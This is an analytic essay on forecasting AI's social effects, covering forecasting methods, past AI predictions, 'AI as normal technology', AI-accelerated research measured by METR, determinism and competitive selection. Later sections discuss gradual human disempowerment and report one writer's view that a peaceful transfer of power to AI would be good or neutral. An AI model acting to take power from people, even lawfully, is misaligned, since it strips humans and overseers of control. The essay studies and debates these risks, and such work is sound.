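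Dewar said that a technology's intended uses were a poor guide to how it would be used. The engineers who built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, wanted to share scarce computers, but within two years its users had turned it into an electronic mail service. Fischer made the same point about the telephone. It is probably the most useful point in Dewar's paper, although a forecaster can learn from it only that some surprise is coming.

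### Two tests of method

Dewar examined one analogy closely. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts forecast better when they have to think of as many analogies as they can. They worried that people who forecast by analogy find one case that supports what they already believe, then stop looking.

In their method, an administrator describes the situation and asks each expert to list similar cases, note similarities and differences, and rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. The administrator, not the expert, then makes the forecast, using the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's experience with a school textbook project shows why this might help. His team expected to finish a proposal in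 18 to 30 months. A colleague knew about similar teams but had not used that knowledge until Kahneman asked about them. The colleague then recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, including a pay dispute between nurses and their employers and a quarrel over a dam. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

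That is a real improvement, but it rests on only eight conflicts. According to Green and Armstrong's 2004 draft, the method did better in seven of them, rising from 50% to 92% for the dam but falling from 73% to 57% for the nurses. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the methods at random. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, and a handful of people decided which one occurred. Someone forecasting a technology's effect on family life has no such list, and may have to wait thirty years to learn what the effect was.

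A much larger test covered society as a whole, though over a shorter period. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, gave teams of social scientists more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures. These included life satisfaction, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the 12 months starting in May 2020. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with newer data.

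Grossmann and his colleagues compared the teams with three simple rules: use the historical average, let the latest figure drift at random, or extend a straight line. The social scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament, and on five in the second. Overall they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, though they did beat the public on four measures. The most accurate scientists tended to have expertise in the subject, work in interdisciplinary teams, use simpler models and base their forecasts on past data. So expertise helped somewhat here, though it hardly helped in the old predictions Wise studied.

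The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast, and understanding slow changes may give a forecaster no advantage over a period of months. Still, the result should worry anyone who makes confident predictions about society without first checking what a straight line would give. Simple rules, however, miss sudden changes. In the imaginary firm whose staff all stayed at the office until the cost of leaving fell far enough, a forecast of "no change" would have been right every month except the month they left.

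### Three forecasts about AI

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations a computer could do, then used an algorithm to extend the answers to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with an estimated risk above 70%. It measures what computers might technically do, and Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. Many people still read it as a forecast of unemployment. As a forecast of unemployment, it looks poor so far, because American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, though AI may have begun to affect hiring in particular jobs.

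Even as an estimate of what machines could do, the figure depended on treating whole occupations as automatable. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers said they did, and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Many people in "automatable" occupations spent part of the day on tasks like dealing with customers. Later events haven't matched the ranking of occupations either. Frey and Osborne gave drivers of heavy trucks a 79% risk, and writers and software developers about 4%. Since then, language models have become able to write prose and code, and the number of truck drivers has risen.

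In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

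Hinton's forecast was more accurate about the technology than about the profession. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support for breast screening led to 29% more detected cancers and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. But reading images is only part of a radiologist's day. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Doctors may also order more scans when scans become quicker to read. A hospital manager could have explained most of this in 2016, which illustrates Pool's lesson that forecasters should consider the market and the technology together.

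The fear that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections had broader support. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the Forum gave AI and the coming elections as reasons. Some people did try to use deepfakes this way, including a political consultant who arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But the Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result.

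Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the others would have been cheap to produce without AI. Lies about politicians were already plentiful, so making them cheaper changed less than people expected. This is decent evidence that deepfakes did not cause a disaster in the 2024 elections. It can't rule out small effects, because nobody could compare voters with similar voters in a world without deepfakes. It is also weak evidence about later elections, because the tools have improved so much.

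### Have forecasters underrated AI and overrated its effects?

These cases suggest that forecasters tend to underrate what AI will be able to do and overrate how quickly society will change as a result. Recent forecasts provide good evidence of the first tendency. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected a score of about 13%, and the best model got 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The panel's AI experts had put the chance of this by then at about 9%, and its "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on other questions, at about 2%.

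Earlier forecasters often made the opposite mistake and overrated AI. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. He overrated both the technology and its effects. Forecasters therefore seem to have underrated AI specifically in language, mathematics and code since about 2021, and the pattern may not hold for machines that have to work in the street.

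The evidence that people overestimate the speed of social effects is weaker than it looks, because famous forecasts are not a fair sample. Journalists remember Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was bold and wrong. Some of the best-known mistakes underestimated change, such as the astronomer Clifford Stoll's claim in *Newsweek* in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Wise, who studied a large collection of predictions rather than famous blunders, found that predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change. Dewar's household figures show that forecasters can badly underestimate adoption. People probably overestimate how soon a profession, a family pattern or an election will look different once a technology exists, but they don't reliably overestimate how soon people will start to use it.

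The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by 2030, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030, rising to 30% by 2040.

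The forecast for working hours is less bold than it sounds because it in effect extends the recent trend in a straight line, an approach Grossmann's results would support. In a separate series of surveys, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. At that rate, about 2.1 points a year, the share would reach about 17% by the end of 2030. The forecast will be much too low if adoption speeds up, as internet adoption did after Dewar wrote.

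When asked about 2040, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the car, and gave a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. A decent survey will be enough to check the figure for working hours in 2031, but the comparison with the printing press will be much harder to check because historians still disagree about how much the press mattered.

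## Is AI too different from earlier technologies for history to help?

A forecaster who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity has already chosen a reference class, the set of past cases to compare AI with. One who compares AI to markets, or to the arrival of a rival species, will make different forecasts from the same facts. Some writers think that no past case is comparable, because no earlier technology could act by itself, do nearly every kind of job, or carry out the research that improves it. These differences are real or may become so, but each undermines only some of the arguments from history.

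### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for continuity between AI and earlier technologies. The title of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, misled some readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In a 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

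On this view, AI is normal because it has economic effects only once people put it to use. Somebody has to build a product around each new capability, firms have to reorganise their work, and regulators may have to approve the result. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed partly because it left out these steps.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most recent version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation depends more on people and organisations than on the models. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They reject technological determinism, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics. But they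 also reject the idea that existing institutions should stay as they are, and ask whether drug testing could be made faster.

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. Doubling the speed of discovery cuts the total from twelve years to ten, and even instant discovery leaves eight. The argument for slow effects is strong when AI speeds up one step and the others must still follow in order, but weak when AI also shortens the later steps or people can skip them. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the argument does not cover misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. A forecast that AI will change employment slowly is therefore no reason to expect cyberattacks to grow slowly.

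### AI as another bureaucracy

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi prefer older precedents. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute classes AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. All of these work by replacing a complicated reality with a usable summary, which Farrell and Shalizi call a coarse-graining. A price summarises what thousands of producers and buyers know, a census category summarises a household, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who asks a model for help with a job application as indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

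Every summary leaves something out. An official who decides benefit claims from a form misses whatever the form has no box for. If the official reads an AI summary of each file instead, they will miss different details. People with unusual lives will probably suffer most again, because a model trained to do well on average tends to do worse on rare cases, and its output may not show when this happens.

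Farrell and Shalizi offer few forecasts. They think the consequences of AI are impossible to predict and that social scientists should map them as they happen. In their view, the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is its latest stage.

The 2025 article made the riskier claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. Farrell was still describing AI as a social technology in a November 2026 interview, Sahay's *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (2026). Models now carry out long tasks by themselves, which makes the contrast with agents harder to defend. But the comparison with bureaucracy hardly depends on that contrast. Unlike a printing press, a tax office also acts, often in ways that none of its employees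 chose, so bureaucracy is the better precedent for AI that acts.

Bureaucracies and armies are an imperfect precedent for AI because they consist of people who can refuse orders. Egypt's soldiers declined to attack the crowds in Tahrir Square in 2011. An AI system in their place would refuse only if its training had led it to. No study of past bureaucracies can show how a government would behave if it no longer needed its officials' consent.

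### What no earlier machine did

The best measure of how far AI can act by itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' "time horizon". This is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

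This weakens the premise that people must do all the work of adoption. A system that can work alone for the equivalent of several days might connect a firm's old databases or rewrite its procedures, work that used to take consultants years. But a 50% success rate is too low for many employers, and most of the tasks involve software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

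Another argument that AI breaks with the past is that it may replace human labour in general, whereas the power loom replaced particular tasks and left people plenty of others. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, but better. If it will, theahura writes, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain. This is the right question, but the conclusion is not a tautology. Patients may insist that a human being take responsibility for a diagnosis, and if computing power is scarce, firms may save it for work where AI's advantage is greatest and hire people for the rest. Such jobs might not pay enough to live on, however. Displaced workers found new jobs in the past because there was always something machines did badly, so the historical record can't show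 what would happen if AI did everything better.

Narayanan, in a note on a chart of automation at the AI company Anthropic, predicts that people will keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He expects no sudden break even if AI does every definable task in most office jobs. His main evidence is that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. This is a fair precedent, but it covers one occupation over about a year.

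The most serious argument for a break is that AI increasingly does the research that improves it. Earlier tools helped to make better tools, as when a lathe cut the parts for a more accurate lathe, but people did the designing. METR tried to measure how much this has changed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

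Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the result because Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. METR discloses the redactions and says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR also faced a problem familiar from Fogel's work on railways. To credit AI with the acceleration, it had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and there was no similar company without AI to compare it with.

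Other evidence suggests that AI does a large part of this research but cannot yet run it alone. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The best achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

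If AI sets the pace of its own improvement, institutions may have less time to adjust between generations of models. That weakens any forecast of adoption based on electricity, since a factory owner who installed electric motors in 1910 did not see electricity get far better every few months. Faster improvement could slow adoption if firms put off reorganising to wait for a better model, or speed it up if the next model is good enough that they don't need to reorganise. Faster AI research also would not by itself shorten the eight years of drug trials.

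Narayanan said in his keynote that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. Its forecast is therefore conditional on there being no discontinuity, and the framework can't be used to estimate how likely one is. Two people may agree about the whole history of electricity and still disagree about AI because one thinks a discontinuity is likely by 2030 and the other doesn't.

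The historian Vinsel told a historians' conference in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). That may be true of most users, but it is weak evidence about whether there will be a discontinuity, because one would begin inside a few AI companies.

### How much of the dispute is about facts?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics dispute the transformationalists' models of progress, while strong skeptics think nobody can make useful predictions so far ahead. Fisher and Severini argue that the camps are divided by three questions that science is unlikely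 to settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a period forecasters should consider, and whether technical progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

A forecast's time frame makes a large difference. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a single accelerating curve from the Big Bang to the 2040s, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead. A war or a decade of slow adoption is too small to see on Kurzweil's curve, but it may explain most of the outcome over ten years.

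Kurzweil has argued for years with the forecaster Theodore Modis over whether progress is exponential or follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Early data can't show which is right. Suppose two quantities both start at 1. One doubles every year, and the other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
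| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

An exponential curve and an S-curve can look the same for five years if the data are slightly noisy, yet by the fifteenth year the exponential can be about 34 times higher. A forecaster who correctly expects an S-curve still has to guess its ceiling. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%. The historian Henry Adams erred in the other direction, calculating in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

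Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that run to the end of the century, but they go too far about the next few years. Whether a machine is truly intelligent matters little to an employer who can use it in place of a clerk. The pace of progress has also become a partly empirical question since they wrote. They cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, which means research effort must double that often to keep progress steady. METR is now trying to measure whether AI can speed up AI research enough to more than offset a similar decline there. A philosophy of history would not make METR's uncertain estimate any better, but better access to the evidence would.

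### Comparing AI with the printing press

Another response is to make the comparisons more exact. In *AI is (not) the new*, the Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) complain that people who call AI the new printing press rarely say which property the two share. They ask that a comparison specify the site (the human activity the technology enters), the governing logic (the principle by which the technology organises that activity) and the technical mechanism that puts the logic into practice. The site matters because the same telegraph wires affected different activities differently, speeding up the news and changing commodity trading.

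They then divide consequences into structural ones, which follow from the mechanism, and contingent ones, which depend on choices and institutions. They class the printing press's ability to produce thousands of identical texts as structural, and the division of the Catholic Church as contingent, because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes who would protect reformers.

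Their own detailed comparisons are with library indexes and encyclopedias. Applied to the press, the method gives something like this:

| | Printing press | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Copying and distributing texts | Answering questions |
| Governing logic | Repeat one fixed text for many readers | Compose a new text for each reader from patterns in many others |
| Mechanism | Movable metal type | A trained network that predicts the next piece of text |
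| Structural consequence | Many nearly identical copies | Answers that don't carry their sources with them |
| Contingent consequences | Who could print, and what | Who owns the models, and what the law requires of them |

Comparing specific findings about printing with AI is more useful than saying that both make knowledge easier to get. Eisenstein's argument that printing helped science depended on distant readers having the same text. Two people who ask a model the same question may get different answers, so that lesson does not apply to AI. Dittmar and Seabold's finding that competition made printers bolder may apply better, since an AI company that depends on one government's contracts might be as cautious as a printer with a monopoly. But that lesson concerns the market for books, and a forecaster could have learned it from newspapers.

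The method is vague on its most important point, what makes a consequence structural. Qadri and colleagues say that the mechanism produces structural consequences, but also that the technology cannot operate without making them possible, which is a different test. The press made a divided Church possible, so the Reformation would count as structural too on the second test. On the first, even their example of identical texts is doubtful, since Johns found that copies of the same London edition could differ.

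It is also unclear which effects come from the technology itself and which come from people's choices about it. Qadri and colleagues call the loss of sources structural because a model blends its training texts before it answers, and they think adding citations afterwards only partly repairs this. But they also suggest restricting models to summarising fixed databases that anyone can check. If that works, the loss of sources results from one way of using a model, and people could choose another. They accept that the distinction between structural effects and choices is open to dispute, and ask whether AI's opacity is unavoidable or results from decisions not to publish training data or fund research into how models work.

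Even with a perfect classification, a forecaster would not know how large or likely a consequence is. Most of what people want to know about printing, including how it affected the Church, concerns contingent consequences. A forecaster who predicted only the structural ones would have been right about the increase in copies but would have made no prediction about Luther's Reformation.

### Which past cases count?

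Forecasters can also get the answer they want by leaving cases out. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on AI and the history of technology, Matthijs Maas collects examples of premodern societies that took surprising technical paths. Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, built a complex, hierarchical society without writing, and Marshall Islanders learned to navigate with charts made of sticks. People who think technology follows one path often reply that such societies were not really technological. Maas compares this reply to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a generalization by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples.

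He considers five ways to define a "real" technological civilisation and finds problems with each. Choosing societies that look like civilisations, with pyramids and roads, selects for the technologies one expected to find. Lasting monuments are a poor guide because much of what people built has vanished. For example, the Kushan rulers of second-century Peshawar built wooden towers at least 400 feet high, which lightning burned down. Counting only societies that treated their people well would exclude many inventive tyrannies, and counting only those that survived would introduce survivorship bias.

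The last definition is the determinist's best answer. It counts premodern technology only so far as it led to the Industrial Revolution, because something fundamental changed then. Heilbroner made this case when he returned to determinism later in his career, arguing that capitalism surrounds technology with an "economic force field", in which prices and profits push firms in similar directions. Technical change therefore looks more accidental in ancient China or Rome than in nineteenth-century America.

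Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody knows which earlier technologies led to it. Only mining matters if the cause was cheap coal, but printing matters if it was the exchange of ideas. He adds that slower change can make older societies better places to study a single invention, because its effects had time to appear before the next invention arrived. He would include premodern cases and weigh each on its merits.

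Heilbroner's point is a good reason to give modern cases more weight, since AI companies compete for profit, but not to ignore older ones. Suppose a forecaster has 16 well-documented technologies, eight from before 1750 and eight from after. One of the older technologies and four of the newer ones changed patterns of work or family life within 30 years. Weighting all 16 equally gives a rate of 31%, using only the newer ones gives 50%, and counting each older case as half a case gives 38% (4.5 out of 12). Because the weights change the estimate this much, a forecaster should choose them before looking at how the cases turned out.

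## Does competition leave societies a choice about AI?

Heilbroner's economic force field acts on firms. In his 2015 article on determinism, Allan Dafoe extended the idea to states and called it military–economic adaptationism. On this view, which could more plainly be called competitive selection, military and economic rivalry forces societies to adopt whatever makes them stronger. If that is right, people can make every decision about a technology and still have little choice about the result.

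### How rivalry narrows the choice

Opponents of determinism often argue, as Lynn White did, that a new device merely opens a door. Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, agreed in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but said that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Every group is free to ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or better armed. That group can then undersell or conquer its neighbours, who must adopt the technology too or lose customers, land and people. After this has happened enough times, the surviving societies use similar technology, including those that would have preferred to do without it.

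How much choice people have depends on the level at which they compete. A hobby potter can keep working by hand, but a commercial pottery has to match its competitors' prices. A government can relieve its potteries of that pressure by binding them all to the same rule, as governments did when they restricted child labour. The country then bears any disadvantage in competition with other countries. This would explain Misa's finding that historians see choice in close studies and determinism in broad ones.

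Dafoe illustrates this with British electricity, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes. Local power systems suited British ideas about democracy, but they became too expensive, and war pushed the country towards a national grid. Dafoe's article refers to the First World War, though in the interview he said the Second. The earlier war fits better, since Parliament authorised the grid in 1926. Rising costs favoured connecting the power stations but did not determine who should own them, and local councils and private companies went on owning most of them until 1948.

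Wars are rare, so competition must work mostly through fear of losing. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. The theory's reliance on fear makes it harder to test, because a ruler who buys cannon for fear of invasion looks much like one who buys them for glory.

Competitive selection removes choice only if rivals can harm a society that falls behind, the technology gives a large advantage, and there are few other ways to get that advantage. If one of two equal economies adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2% to 4% a year, it will be almost twice as large as the other after 35 years. If the technology raises growth only to 2.1%, the gap will be less than 4%, and the other country can refuse the technology without falling far behind. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks the fear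 of losing ground to an adversary still moves governments.

### Simultaneous invention and parallel civilisations

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, think societies have little real choice about AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They conclude that AI that fully replaces human workers is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it.

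Much of their evidence comes from simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

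Such cases show that inventions often do not depend on one person, but a list of them cannot show how inevitable invention is. Suppose inventors arrive at each possible invention independently and at random over a decade.

| Average number of inventors per possible invention | Possible inventions that nobody makes | Share of actual inventions with more than one inventor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
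| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

With an average of one inventor, rival claims would be common, but more than a third of possible inventions would still be missing after ten years. Barnett and colleagues do not count the inventions that had only one inventor, so their examples fit any row. They quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple discovery was the dominant pattern in science. If he was right, the last row is the most realistic.

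Even then, Hall and Héroult were not fully independent, since they knew much the same chemistry and wanted the same cheap metal. Losing one of them would have made little difference, but a ban or a collapse in demand could have stopped both. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that governments are powerless.

Barnett and colleagues also compare the Aztecs with the Spanish. The two societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years before Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, money, monarchs and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that certain social structures must emerge at certain stages. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport.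 The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that they could have used handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

The wheel is a good counterexample to the claim that every society develops technologies in the same sequence. It is weaker evidence against competitive selection, which requires contact between rivals. Mesoamericans managed without carts while their rivals did too. Then the Spanish arrived with ships, steel and horses, and conquered the Aztecs with the help of local allies and smallpox.

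### Changing what is competitive

Barnett and colleagues later narrow their claim to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. They say governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity were good substitutes. Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say that any technology a society gave up must not have mattered enough. The objection is fair when applied to explanations made after the event, but the claim becomes testable if someone estimates a technology's advantage before checking whether societies resisted it.

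Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar power once cost far more than coal, but governments subsidised it, and producers learned to make it cheaply. Suppose solar power costs four times as much as coal, and each doubling of total production cuts its cost by 20%. After seven doublings, its cost falls to 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the original, which makes it cheaper than coal. A government that pays for the early doublings changes which technology competition favours. Renewables produce nearer a third of all electricity than the "close to half" that Drago claims, but this exaggeration doesn't undermine his example.

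He wants companies to do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He argues that such tools would have more customers and so improve faster. He co-founded a company that builds them, so he has a commercial interest in this, just as the founders of Mechanize have one in automation. Part of his case is also out of date, because it relied on the weakness of the AI agents of 2025, and METR has since measured models completing tasks that take skilled people a day or more. Tools for workers will stay competitive only where a person with AI does better than AI alone, and subsidies may not be enough to keep that true.

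Dafoe likes the general idea of developing safer technologies first. His example is inventing the seatbelt before the car. But he told 80,000 Hours that steering technology is hard, because someone must find two workable paths that others have not already taken, then foresee where each leads. The poor record of forecasts about social effects supports his doubt about foresight. That doubt matters less for a seatbelt, whose main effect is obvious, than for a choice between whole kinds of AI.

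### Why a determinist might expect the worst

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, accepts that how a society produces things largely shapes its character, but argues that this is a reason to worry. Governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals have less need to treat their citizens well, a pattern called the resource curse. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour might also have less need to treat them well.

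Barnett and colleagues offer abundance and medical cures as reasons for optimism, but they give no argument that most people would share in them. Barnett had earlier guessed, in a passage that Drago quotes, that wages had a two-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 100 years. The founders argue elsewhere that governments already redistribute on a huge scale and would continue to. Democracies do so today, but their voters are also workers and taxpayers, so the record does not show whether redistribution would continue if voters no longer worked or paid taxes.

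*Water Above the Ocean* adds that how a society reaches an outcome matters even if the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada's gradual independence was very different from India's, in which hundreds of thousands died. Delay also causes harm, which in the essay includes the deaths that self-driving cars could prevent.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors developed the fear that citizens will no longer be needed into a forecast. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its ideas. As AI takes over these roles, an institution that insists on human labour or human decisions becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals. Firms and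 governments therefore have reason to hand more work and decisions to AI, and people lose influence even if no AI system ever seizes power.

The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect workers. The forecast depends on strong competition and on AI that can replace people in nearly every important role, but not on anyone intending harm.

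One dispute is over whether people are protected more by rulers' need for workers or by their need for soldiers. In a discussion beneath a post by Kulveit, a commenter argued that rulers had always needed the masses to work and had usually treated them badly. On this view, conditions improved when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, so automating war is a greater danger than automating other work. One of the paper's authors replied that money can partly be converted into military power, since a state with enough of it can hire mercenaries. If soldiers matter most, armed drones are a more important warning sign for forecasters than office job losses.

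Barnett said in the same discussion that a violent AI takeover would be bad, but that a peaceful, lawful transfer of power would probably be good or at least neutral. He and Kulveit therefore disagree less about what may happen than about whether it is acceptable and whether anyone can prevent it. Kulveit thinks humanity could become better at coordinating, and so at choosing which technologies to pursue. That would weaken competitive pressure, but he offers little evidence that coordination will improve in time.

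### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says that Kulveit's paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next more likely. Both papers leave out negative feedback, such as strikes, revolts and new laws, which could slow or reverse the process. They also assume that AI will spread fairly uniformly, although Europe, China and the United States regulate it differently.

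The original paper is less one-sided than that. It proposes rules requiring human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, which would all act as negative feedback. It warns that these measures sacrifice some of AI's benefits, which gives people a reason to evade them. As Jedlička acknowledges, it also considers revolt, but it predicts that AI will make security forces less dependent on people who might refuse orders. It does not explain who would organise resistance, or when.

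Timing may decide whether societies have a choice, because strikes work best while employers still need the strikers. Jedlička argues that people will react to the expected arrival of powerful AI, not just to its effects, and calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a "social singularity". If he is right, resistance could come while workers and soldiers still have leverage. But it could also backfire, because an employer facing a strike has more reason to automate.

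His historical examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it succeeds. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines from 1811, and mechanisation continued. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 were more successful. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale for many years. Farm labour in southern England was cheap, so farmers lost little by doing without the machines. This fits competitive selection, which predicts that resistance will work best where the technology offers only a small advantage.

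### Societies that held back

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603. He told 80,000 Hours that the government brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. The regime fell in 1868, and Japan set out to learn the West's industrial methods.

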